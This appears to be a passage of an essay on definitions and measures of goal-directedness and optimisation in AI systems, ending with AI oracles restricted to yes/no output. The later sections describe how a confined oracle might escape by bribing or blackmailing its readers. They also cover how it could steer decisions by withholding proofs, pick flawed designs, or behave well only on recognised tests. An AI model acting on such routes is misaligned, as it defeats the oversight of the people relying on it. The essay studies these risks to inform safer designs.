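The changes also need to happen one at a time. If the cheese moved to the left and the ice got so bad that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, going right would be the best choice again. A mouse that adapted perfectly would then look the same as one that always went right.

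Kenton and colleagues prove that the test gives the correct classification under certain assumptions, mainly that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set the other mechanisms in any way. They work out their examples on paper, and running the full procedure on a real system could take a long time. In its simplest form, the procedure compares every ordered pair of variables under every setting of the rest. Ten variables with two values each would require up to 90 × 2⁸ = 23,040 comparisons, each repeated many times so that the system can learn.

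### The thermostat and its designers

Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on whether its designers are part of the system. An existing thermostat won't adapt to a heater that cools, so Kenton and colleagues say it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known the heater would cool, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

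They treat reinforcement learning the same way. Most trained policies would change only if somebody retrained them, so the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally isn't. They consider this an important insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A system with a fixed output can't pass the test on its own, because passing requires switching to another policy when the consequences change, and it has only one. If bottles came with a wider neck, a lid would stay the same and no longer fit, but its manufacturer would start making wider lids. The lid and its manufacturer therefore pass when treated as one system. The rock in the pipe has no manufacturer, so it fails even when its origin is included, unless a plumber chose it from a heap for its size.

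The ordinary thermostat shows that having two outputs isn't enough to pass, but a thermostat with memory and a second policy could pass with the same two outputs. Suppose it records whether the room gets warmer or colder while the switch is on, and reverses its rule if the temperature keeps moving the wrong way. After the electrician's mistake, it would chill the room for a while and then start switching on only when the room was too warm.

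Neither choice of boundary is much help to Filan's programmer, who wants to know whether a trained controller is an optimiser. If the system includes the training process, almost any trained controller will pass. If it doesn't, a controller with frozen weights will usually fail, even if it is very good at pursuing a metric that nobody intended. The exceptions are controllers that can detect a change from their inputs. For instance, a language model might press a different button after reading that someone had swapped the labels, without any change to its weights.

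The choice of variables can also make a passive object count as a decision. In another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, somebody builds it, and its readings are either correct or not. If the model includes all three steps, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are its goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer counts as the decision, because people who used a different temperature scale would have made a different thermometer. The same could happen to a bottle lid in a model that left out the factory.

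### Predicting the output from a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the causal test relies on someone labelling certain variables as mechanisms. The test finds an agent in the mouse example with those labels and none without them, although the causal structure is essentially the same. It also gives only a yes or a no. They propose a score instead, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. The calculation has four steps:

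1. Choose the decisions to examine and a utility function that represents the suspected goal.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible.
3. Of these policies, take the one that best predicts the system's actual choices, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice.
4. Subtract the score of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability.

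Step 2 allows for systems that pursue a goal imperfectly. For a single decision with n options, the result is

MEG = max E[log π(choice | observations) − log(1/n)],

where MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness" and the maximum is over the policies π from step 2. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose a device has two options, one of which is better on each occasion, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The policy that best predicts the device also picks the better option 90% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 bits, which is about 0.53 bits higher than the log₂ ½ = −1 bit for a uniform guess. MacDermott and colleagues give a similar example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, for which the difference is 0.19 with natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits.

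They prove that the score is never negative and never exceeds the sum, over all decisions, of log n, where n is the number of options in each decision. The upper limit holds because a probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and subtracting the logarithm of the uniform guess, log(1/n), adds log n. A system with only one possible output therefore scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and one with a binary output scores at most 1 bit per decision. On Garrabrant's measure, by contrast, a binary device's score grew without limit as the device became more reliable.

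A device that always makes the worse of two choices also scores 1 bit, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If no choice makes a difference, every policy is equally successful, and the most random of them is the uniform guess itself. A sealed computer therefore scores zero for any goal outside the box that its output can't influence, however clever its program is. It may still score highly for goals about the contents of its own memory.

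### What a score of zero leaves open

A system with a score of zero may still have a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives several cases that suggest this. In one, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its best possible behaviour is the same as random behaviour. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

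They point out that when there is no cheese, zero is both the highest and the lowest score any behaviour could get. Every system with a fixed output also has upper and lower limits of 0, so we can't tell from its score what it would do if it had a second option.

One response is to measure ability separately. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) examines how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, it estimates those capabilities in controlled conditions, works out the best a model could do with them, and compares that with what the model does. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks, and most were not fully goal-directed. This approach can distinguish a system that does nothing because it can't act from one that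 can but doesn't, although the system must have some abilities to measure.

MacDermott and colleagues' experiments show how the score depends on the difficulty of the goal. In a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff squares between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal region from one square to four and calculated the score of an optimal policy each time. With natural logarithms, the scores were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. They explain the overall fall by saying that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation, but the slight rise at the end doesn't fit this explanation.

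When a neural network instead searched for whichever goal best predicted the behaviour, the average scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its path better than the official one. In another experiment, the agent acted at random some of the time. When 10% of its moves were random, it scored 2.4 for the official goal and 26.1 for the best-fitting one. At 70%, both scores were 0.1 or less.

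Searching for the best-fitting goal is risky if the candidates are too broad. As MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. They avoid this by defining goals over the effects of the actions, not the actions themselves.

### A goal or a mechanical rule

A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour better than random guessing, but a simple mechanical rule might predict it equally well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare the two kinds of description in *Agents and Devices*. A "device" description lists what the system outputs for each input. An "agent" description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best available actions towards it. They start with a 50% probability for each, then use Bayes' rule to update these probabilities as they observe the system's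 behaviour.

They call the thermostat a borderline case. "Start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description is much better. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a neural network that only reacts to the current position. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So an agent description can be the better one even when the system doesn't plan ahead.

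To test the method, they moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could take account of what was in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. The agent descriptions had one of the balloons as a goal. The odds below follow from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report:

| Path of the triangle | Better description |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | device, by more than 200 million to 1 |
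| Goes straight to a balloon | agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | device, by about 12 to 1 |

The detour favours the agent description more strongly than the direct route does, because the balloon was hard to reach and the longer path provides more evidence. In a further case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent description that allowed changes of goal did much better than the device description, but one with a fixed goal did worse.

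Kenton and colleagues object that this kind of comparison is of little use when a system makes only one binary decision, because any description of the decision is already so short that mentioning a goal can't make it shorter. They also object that the method looks only at what a system actually does, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes checking whether a system's physical behaviour is consistent with its having beliefs and acting optimally on them towards a goal. This avoids comparing descriptions, but a system that does very little can easily pass the check.

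### The silent smoke alarm

In a house without smoke, nobody can tell a working alarm's chosen null from a dead alarm's fixed output just by listening.

Under Orseau and colleagues' formulas, an alarm's silence is weak evidence about whether it is an agent. Suppose the device description allows different responses to smoke and clean air, and the only goal considered is for the horn to sound when there is smoke and not otherwise. After T days without smoke, the device and agent descriptions both give the silence a probability of 1/(T + 1). Each alarm's probability of being an agent therefore stays at 50%, even after ten years.

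Suppose the record covers ten occasions with smoke and ten without. The working alarm gets all twenty right, and its probability of being an agent rises to about 85%. The dead alarm gets ten right and ten wrong, which favours the device description by about 32,000 to 1. The 85% figure is on the high side, because the device description has separate responses to smoke and clean air that must each be inferred from the record, while a single goal covers both. If the device description also started with a single rule, "sound if there is smoke", the alarm would be a borderline case like the thermostat.

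MacDermott and colleagues' score also depends on how often there is smoke. Suppose we count two options for both alarms, and treat a false alarm as being as bad as a missed fire:

| Share of occasions with smoke | Working alarm | Dead alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
| 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If there is never any smoke, the dead alarm gets the maximum score, because silence is always the right choice. If there is smoke on one occasion in ten, it is right 90% of the time and scores the same as the device in the earlier example. We could give it 0 bits throughout by counting only one option, but only if we already knew it was dead. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score can change with the range of situations, and suggest that deliberately changing the situation might solve the problem.

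Waiting longer without smoke does little to show whether a silent alarm works. If a working alarm goes off for no reason once in 1,000 days on average, it has about a 69% chance of staying silent for a year without smoke, while a dead one is certain to. A year's silence therefore favours a dead alarm by only about 1.4 to 1. But if a working alarm detects smoke 99% of the time, a single silence in smoke favours a dead alarm by 100 to 1.

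There are several ways to intervene, with different costs:

- **Pressing the test button** takes a second. It checks the battery and the horn, but on many models it doesn't check whether smoke can set them off.
- **Spraying test smoke** at the sensor costs a few pounds and takes about a minute. It separates the working alarm from the dead one, because it shows whether the output depends on the smoke.
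- **Changing what the horn does** tests for agency in Kenton and colleagues' sense. For example, someone could connect the horn's circuit to a lock, so that sounding the alarm traps people inside. The working alarm would still go off in smoke, so it would fail this test just as the dead alarm would. This would have to be done on a workbench.
- **Telling the manufacturer about the change** tests the alarm together with its designers. They would probably redesign it, but the result might take months and cost a great deal.

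Even after an alarm passes a smoke test, we might not know exactly what it is for. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that runs to some cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just not to be hungry. An alarm that sounds in smoke could likewise be a detector of fires or only of particles in the air. Burning some toast would help to tell which, since a perfect fire detector would stay silent. To distinguish two candidate goals, we need a situation in which they require different outputs, and each test of a binary output can only divide the candidates into two groups.

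Unlike a smoke alarm, a more capable system might be able to recognise that it is being tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour is becoming a weaker sign of alignment as AI systems improve, because behaving well may be useful to a system with the wrong objective. There is also no agreed way to measure such a system's objective. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to be done.

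## Looking for a search inside the system

Someone who has a program's source code or a neural network's weights can look for optimisation directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through candidates, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score highly on an objective function. This function is a rule that gives each candidate a score, and the system has to represent it explicitly.

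"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser by its internal structure, not by its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, however well it holds the water in, because it runs no algorithm.

They are mainly interested in trained systems. They call the training process the *base optimiser*, and if the model it produces is itself an optimiser, they call that model a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The controller that Filan's programmer worries about would be a mesa-optimiser.

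### A route planner that prints one word

This definition doesn't refer to the size of the output. A route planner could generate routes between two places, add up their lengths and keep the shortest, just as it would to print full directions, and then report only whether that route is under 10 km.

If we delete the line that prints the word, the planner still searches, so it still qualifies as an optimiser. Flint's sealed computer, which optimised its memory but not the room, was a similar case. But many compilers remove calculations whose results are never used. The running program would then contain no search even though the source code does, so an inspector should check the compiled version.

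### Two programs with the same answers

Suppose a town has 2,000 junctions and 3,000 stretches of road. Two programs each take a pair of junctions and answer whether a route under 10 km connects them. One searches a map, and the other looks up the answer in a table of 1,000 pairs that somebody filled in earlier. When we test both on those 1,000 pairs, each gives 600 yeses and 400 noes, all correct.

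| Definition or measure | Searching program | Stored table |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | optimiser | not an optimiser |
| Yudkowsky's score, against random answers | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| MacDermott and colleagues' score, for answering correctly | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Kenton and colleagues' causal test | fails | fails |
| Flint's definition, with the right answer in memory as the target | fails for some disturbances | fails |

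The two scores are equal because they depend only on the answers. Both programs fail the causal test because neither would answer differently if its answers had different effects, for instance if drivers started doing the opposite of what they were told.

The last row shows that a search need not correct its own errors. Suppose the shortest route between two junctions is 12 km, and someone changes the search program's record of the shortest length found so far to 3 km. No route will beat that, so the program will wrongly answer yes. Conversely, a ball in a valley recovers from a push without searching for anything.

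We can tell the programs apart by testing them on new inputs. The table has no entry for a new pair, so its author has to choose a default answer. If the default is "no" and the new pairs resemble the old ones, the table will be right about 40% of the time, while the searching program will still be right every time. If the table covered every pair in town, we would have to change the town instead, for example by closing a bridge and updating the map. That would change some of the searching program's answers but none of the table's.

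A big enough table could also cover every possible bridge closure, so no finite set of answers proves that a program searches. Hubinger made a similar point in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. In his example, a model is trained to reach the end of small mazes, where there is always a green arrow. One model might learn to reach the end and another to reach the arrow, and they would behave differently only in a maze with the arrow somewhere else. Hubinger thinks we therefore need to know about a model's internals, since we often care about behaviour we haven't seen yet.

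One reason to expect search in practice is that it can take less storage than a table of answers. The town has 2,000 × 1,999 = 3,998,000 ordered pairs of junctions, so a full table takes about 500 kilobytes at one bit per answer. The map takes about 14 kilobytes if each stretch of road needs 38 bits for its two ends and its length, and a search program can be short. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training processes that favour short descriptions may therefore produce a general maze-solver, even if the only training example is one long maze.

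They also give a simple model of when search pays. Training has P bits of optimisation power to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a different policy. Building x bits of search into the model costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the tasks, so each task gets

(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose it takes 100 bits of training to build in one bit of search, which then helps on every task. If training used those 100 bits on ready-made answers for N kinds of task instead, each kind would gain 100/N bits, so search is better when N is more than 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that this model makes questionable assumptions. A penalty on running time would favour ready-made answers, and they conjecture that the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a given problem can never be a mesa-optimiser.

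### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to this definition, which he thinks covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. In *selection*, the process can try many candidates, and only its final choice matters. In *control*, there is one attempt, and each step affects what the controller can do next. *Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target in space. A heat-seeking missile steers towards the target, while a device that could teleport someone to any point and back could look for it by selection.

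The search-based definition excludes controllers that don't search, such as thermostats. It also excludes plants, which Demski describes as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world, but it doesn't meet the definition if it steers by a formula. Demski thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they start to search. He also suggests that a powerful controller without any search could be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't explicitly plan to turn against its operators.

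Chess programs are both selectors and controllers. They select each move by searching through many possible continuations, but in a real game they are also controllers, because they can't take a move back. They are good selectors if they pick good moves according to their own model of the game, and good controllers if they win. A program with a mistake in its rule for castling could be an excellent selector but a poor controller. The route planner whose answer nobody sees is an extreme case, since it selects perfectly but has no effect on anything.

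### Searching now or using an earlier search

*Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* draws a related distinction between direct and amortised optimisers. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each situation as it arises. An amortised optimiser applies a mapping from situations to responses that it has already learned. It is called amortised because the computation used to learn the mapping is spread over all its later uses.

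A reader of the essay gave an example from language models. Developers with a reward model, which scores how good an answer is, can have the language model write many answers to each question and keep the one that scores highest, which is direct optimisation. Or they can use the reward model to train the language model until it usually writes a good answer the first time. Training takes more computation in advance but much less per question.

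A search can produce a yes/no classifier that does no searching itself. Suppose a spam filter counts suspicious words and blocks any email that has more than a certain number. To set that number, a training program tries each threshold from 0 to 100 on 1,000 labelled emails and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. This takes 101,000 comparisons. The finished filter makes one comparison per email. It stores the chosen threshold but no list of candidates and no count of mistakes, so it does not optimise anything itself.

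Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that neural networks that classify images are, in general, products of optimisation but do not perform it. Flint also denies that a face recogniser optimises, but for a different reason, which is that it doesn't correct disturbances.

Many classifiers, however, compute one score for "yes" and another for "no", and output whichever is higher. Read literally, this is a search through two possible outputs for the one that scores best. But subtracting one score from the other and checking whether the result is positive always gives the same answer, and that looks like the spam filter's single comparison. It would be odd if such a trivial rewrite turned an optimiser into a non-optimiser, so I think search is best treated as a matter of degree, with a choice between two candidates near the bottom of the scale. *Selection vs Control* allows for this by treating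 a filter that accepts some items and rejects others as the most basic kind of selection, limited because it gets only one round.

Writers disagree about whether a network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers can search at all. The essay on amortised optimisation argues that powerful search would be hard to fit into such a network, because tree search needs loops and branches. One critic replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. Others pointed out that language models read their own earlier output, so a search could extend over many passes, and that people can build a direct optimiser around an amortised one. Someone who inspects only the network could therefore miss a search in the program that calls it.

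### Changing the goal

A different proposal defines an optimiser as a system that could easily be given another goal. For each of a very wide variety of objectives, there must be a short and concrete change that would make the system do unusually well on that objective. A change is short if its description is much shorter than what it would take to describe a suitable system from scratch.

The searching program does well on this test. Replacing road lengths with driving times makes it look for fast routes, and replacing them with tolls makes it look for cheap ones. With the stored table, each new goal could require up to 1,000 new answers. A toaster fails because making it produce paperclips would mean designing a paperclip machine from scratch. The thermostat is less clear, because its dial makes the target temperature easy to change but offers only a narrow range of goals.

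The proposal resembles Flint's retargetability, but it uses the ease of changing a system's goal to decide what counts as an optimiser, while Flint used it to describe optimising systems. It also has the advantage of counting systems that optimise badly, as Filan wanted. Its author noticed two problems. Someone could entangle a search with its goal so thoroughly that no short change would redirect it. And a huge collection of unrelated tricks, one for each goal, would count as an optimiser if it had a switch to choose between them. The author didn't mind the second problem much, because such a collection would be dangerous anyway.

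### Planning in a network that outputs moves

A search can be hard to identify in real code. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program in which the variable "my_utility" holds the length of the path and "my_maximizer" holds, by mistake, a function that minimises. Someone who read only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Neural networks don't have such names at all. Hubinger said in the same interview that he had no idea how often trained networks are mesa-optimisers, though he guessed that most weren't.

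In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network outputs one move at a time, such as up or left. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how the game works.

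They counted this as planning only if the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for the plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal values. For each square, a probe took the 32 values at the matching position in one layer and predicted which way the network would next push a box off that square, if at all. Another set of probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Each probe chose among five possible answers and had only 160 parameters, so it could compute little itself. Probes that read the network did far better than probes that read the board directly, which suggests that the predictions were already in the network.

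The predictions for the whole board formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once. In some examples, the network appeared to start planning a short route, then switch to a longer one because the first was blocked. When the researchers kept the player still for the first five turns, the probes' predictions of its later moves got steadily more accurate, as they would if the network were using the time to improve its plan.

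To find out whether the plans affected the moves, the researchers built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network normally takes. They added values to the network's internal state that corresponded to "never" along the short route and to the first step of the long one, then counted how often it solved the level the long way. As a control, they added random values of similar size.

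| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, values from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random values | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, values from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random values | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

I find this convincing evidence that the plans guide the moves, although the effect on boxes in the first layer is modest. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it comes mostly from examples. The probes looked for planned moves, not an objective function, so they don't show that the network meets the other half of Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

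Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second Sokoban network, a ResNet, which has no loops. This counts somewhat against the view that a fixed series of layers can't search. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Recovering a model from either-or choices

Most planning needs a *world model*, something that predicts what each action will lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that we can recover such a model from a sufficiently capable agent's choices, without opening it up. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with some probability p, which the robot has learned but we don't know. The method goes as follows:

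1. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Over ten pushes, the door has to open at most r times, or it has to open more than r times.
2. See from the robot's actions which of the two it goes for.
3. Repeat this with r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and note where its choice switches.

If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so with r = 2 a perfect agent chooses "more than two". The chance of at most three is 65%, so with r = 3 it switches to "at most three". Someone who sees the switch at 3 can infer that p is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 pushes, a switch at 30 would put p between about 0.296 and 0.306. An observer can therefore infer a number as precisely as we like from enough binary choices.

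The agent needn't be perfect. Let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, and let n be the largest number of sub-goals it can handle in sequence. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked well on agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

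The theorem excludes two kinds of agent that matter for null and binary outputs. One is an agent with a fixed output, which makes the same "choice" whatever goal we give it, so the theorem requires at least two actions. The older good regulator theorem, which Ashby published with Roger Conant in 1970, is supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that this "model" could be a policy of doing the same thing in every state, like the device that always presses the reset button.

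A second theorem covers *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals that their first action achieves or fails to achieve. Nobody can use such an agent's choices to bound the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. To turn on a light, for example, it only has to know which switch is more likely to work, and that switch might work 90% of the time or 60%. So a thermostat that chose its output only for its immediate effect could do its job perfectly without a world model of this kind.

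Both theorems assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment. More importantly, a world model in the policy doesn't imply a search. Suppose the stored table covered every pair of junctions in town and every limit from 1 km to 16 km. For any two junctions less than 16 km apart, four yes/no questions would find the distance to within a kilometre, because each question can halve the range. The table would contain all this information about the town's distances, but the system would still only look up answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

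### Search without effect

Someone could object that calling a system an optimiser is pointless if its search affects nothing. The planner whose answer is discarded has the same effect on the town's traffic as a program that adds up random numbers for the same length of time. Bush and colleagues' third condition would exclude the planner because its plans influence no action. Demski likewise notes that we ultimately judge an agent by the true consequences.

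The usual reply is that the search may not stay disconnected. If a programmer passes the planner's result to a self-driving van, the van will start taking short routes, even though the search itself hasn't changed. Connecting a bottle cap to the van would achieve nothing. Hubinger and colleagues similarly worry that unintended search could lead a system to take extreme actions its programmers never planned for. They are most concerned about objectives and search methods that also work in the real world, so a search confined to a chess position would worry them less.

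However, this reply applies to more than search. If the programmer connected the stored table to the van instead, the table would also affect real journeys, as long as they were among its 1,000 pairs. In an extreme case, a drone that took over planets by reflex, without searching, would be as dangerous as one that planned. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

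Search adds the ability to handle inputs that nobody prepared for, such as the van's first trip after a bridge closes. If Filan's programmer finds a search whose result the program doesn't use, it is therefore worth recording what the search looks for, because a later edit elsewhere in the program could start using the result.

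## Judging an AI that may answer only yes or no

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI system restricted to answering questions. The restriction applies only to its output, so it may contain a search of any power. According to *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017), oracles are attractive because they can influence the world only through the people using them, but could still help researchers with hard problems in AI design. The paper lists a further restriction of letting the oracle answer only "yes" or "no".

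The further restriction responds to a problem with unrestricted answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that only the oracle's answers leave its box, and point out that these may be enough for it to escape. A sufficiently skilled oracle might bribe or blackmail its readers into releasing it, or give advice whose side effects lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as picking from a list of outputs, at least one of which leads to escape. If escape earns the highest reward, an oracle that maximises reward will pick such an output.

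Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose its answer from a short list that leaves out anything that might free it. An unrestricted answer of 1,000 letters and spaces could take 27¹⁰⁰⁰ forms (about 4,755 bits), too many for anyone to check. A yes/no answer can take only two, and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either would get the oracle released.

### From free answers to a 0 or a 1

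Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue in which two characters shrink an oracle's output step by step. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions is obviously safer than one that acts. Bob replies that "do nothing except answer questions" is a hard goal to specify, and that the restriction gives up much of what the AI could achieve. He also objects to an oracle that writes the code for an unrestricted AI, because it would be as useful as the unrestricted AI but no easier to make safe.

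Alice then puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers. Bob worries about signals the builders never intended, so Alice adds more layers of isolation and fixes the time of each answer. Eventually she cuts the answer to a few bits.

Bob asks what anyone could do with a few bits. Alice suggests asking the AI which of two plans is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that if the AI has the wrong goals, its answer could steer the future towards a hostile AI, perhaps one that nobody has built yet.

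In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI writes a proof of it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. Each line of the proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check it. The program prints 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

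### Naming a plan and supplying a proof

Alice's last two designs both have a binary output, but they give the AI different amounts of freedom. Like the smoke alarm, an AI that compares plans A and B can respond in four ways. It can name the better plan, name the worse one, always name A or always name B. Nothing outside the AI rules out any of these.

With the proof checker, an AI that can find every proof has only two ways to respond:

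| The AI | The theorem has a proof | The theorem has no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a proof if there is one | 1 | 0 |
| Never supplies a proof | 0 | 0 |

If the checker has no bugs, the AI cannot get a 1 for a theorem that has no proof. In Garrabrant's terms, it can prevent a 1 but can't ensure one, so it doesn't control what the checker prints, whereas the AI that compares plans does control its answer.

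An AI can still influence what happens by choosing to return a null output instead of a proof. Suppose a laboratory will build reactor A if the AI proves that A meets a safety specification, and reactor B otherwise. An AI that favoured B could get it built by returning a null output, even if it could prove that A met the specification, and nobody would believe anything false about A.

How much people can learn from a 0 depends on how far they trust the AI to try. Suppose half of the theorems they submit have proofs, and the AI can find 90% of those proofs. If it always tries, a 0 leaves a 9% chance that the theorem has a proof. If it withholds half of the proofs it finds, the chance rises to 35%. People could estimate how often it withholds proofs by submitting theorems they can already prove, though a capable AI might recognise these tests and cooperate only on them.

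### Problems with a checkable "yes"

A later proposal extends the provability oracle to NP, the class of problems whose positive answers a computer can check quickly. One example is whether a van can make a round trip through 50 shops in under 200 km. There are about 3 × 10⁶² possible round trips, far too many to try, but if the AI submits one, the checker only has to add up 50 distances. The checker then prints 1 or 0 and discards the route.

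A 1 proves that a short enough route exists, but a 0 might mean that there is no such route, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. For problems like this, no known method can confirm a 0 as quickly as a 1.

Knowing that a route exists doesn't tell the driver where to go. The proposal therefore recovers full answers through a series of yes/no questions, each asking whether there is a solution that begins in a certain way. This works badly if people treat every missing proof as a "no". Suppose a design is a string of three letters, each A or B, and only ABB, BAB and BBA meet the specification:

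1. People ask whether any working design begins with A. The AI can submit ABB, which leads them to that design, or submit nothing, in which case they conclude that the first letter is B.
2. If they have settled on B, they ask whether any working design begins with BA. The AI can submit BAB, or again submit nothing and send them on to BB.
3. If they have settled on BB, they ask about BBA, and the AI submits it.

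The AI can therefore lead people to any of the three working designs without the checker ever printing a false 1. If one of them had a hidden flaw that the specification didn't mention, the AI could choose that one.

The proposal fixes this by asking for the solution that comes first in alphabetical order and requiring a proof for every "no" as well as every "yes". Only ABB would then be acceptable, and the AI could either lead people to it or fail to answer.

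Proving a "no" may require an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks the AI random questions. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He hides them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks a friend whether he did. If the balls were identical, the friend would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. If the friend is right every time, the man can be confident that the balls differ without seeing the difference or trusting his friend.

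Exchanges like this can settle any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. That includes perfect play in many games. But the proposal's author didn't know how much extra work the AI would have to do to take part, and any bug in the checker could undermine the guarantee.

The proposal was meant to achieve a "pivotal act", an action big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Its author thought that proofs, software and codebreaking would be impressive but not enough for this. Nanotechnology might be enough if someone could specify it mathematically, although Yudkowsky thinks plans this powerful are dangerous whoever carries them out.

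### From one question to 100

Suppose a committee begins with 1,024 plans, shortlists two and asks an oracle which is better. The committee has removed 9 of the 10 bits of uncertainty about which plan to choose, and the oracle removes the last one. Similarly, whoever built the switch between two futures had already done most of the narrowing. If both shortlisted plans are harmless, a malicious answer can only lead to the worse one.

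If the committee asks 100 linked questions, with each pair of plans depending on the previous answers, this protection mostly disappears. The answers can select one of 2¹⁰⁰ plans, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Inspecting a billion plans every second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a thousandth of them. The committee still writes every question, but it cannot have approved every plan the answers could select.

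With proofs, the count depends on what people do when one is missing:

| Arrangement for 100 linked questions | Results the AI can choose between | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The AI names the better of two plans each time | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 |
| The AI supplies a proof or nothing, and people carry on either way | up to 2¹⁰⁰ | up to 100 |
| The AI must prove every "yes" and "no", and people stop at the first missing answer | 101 | 6.7 |
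| As above, but people discard everything unless all 100 answers arrive | 2 | 1 |

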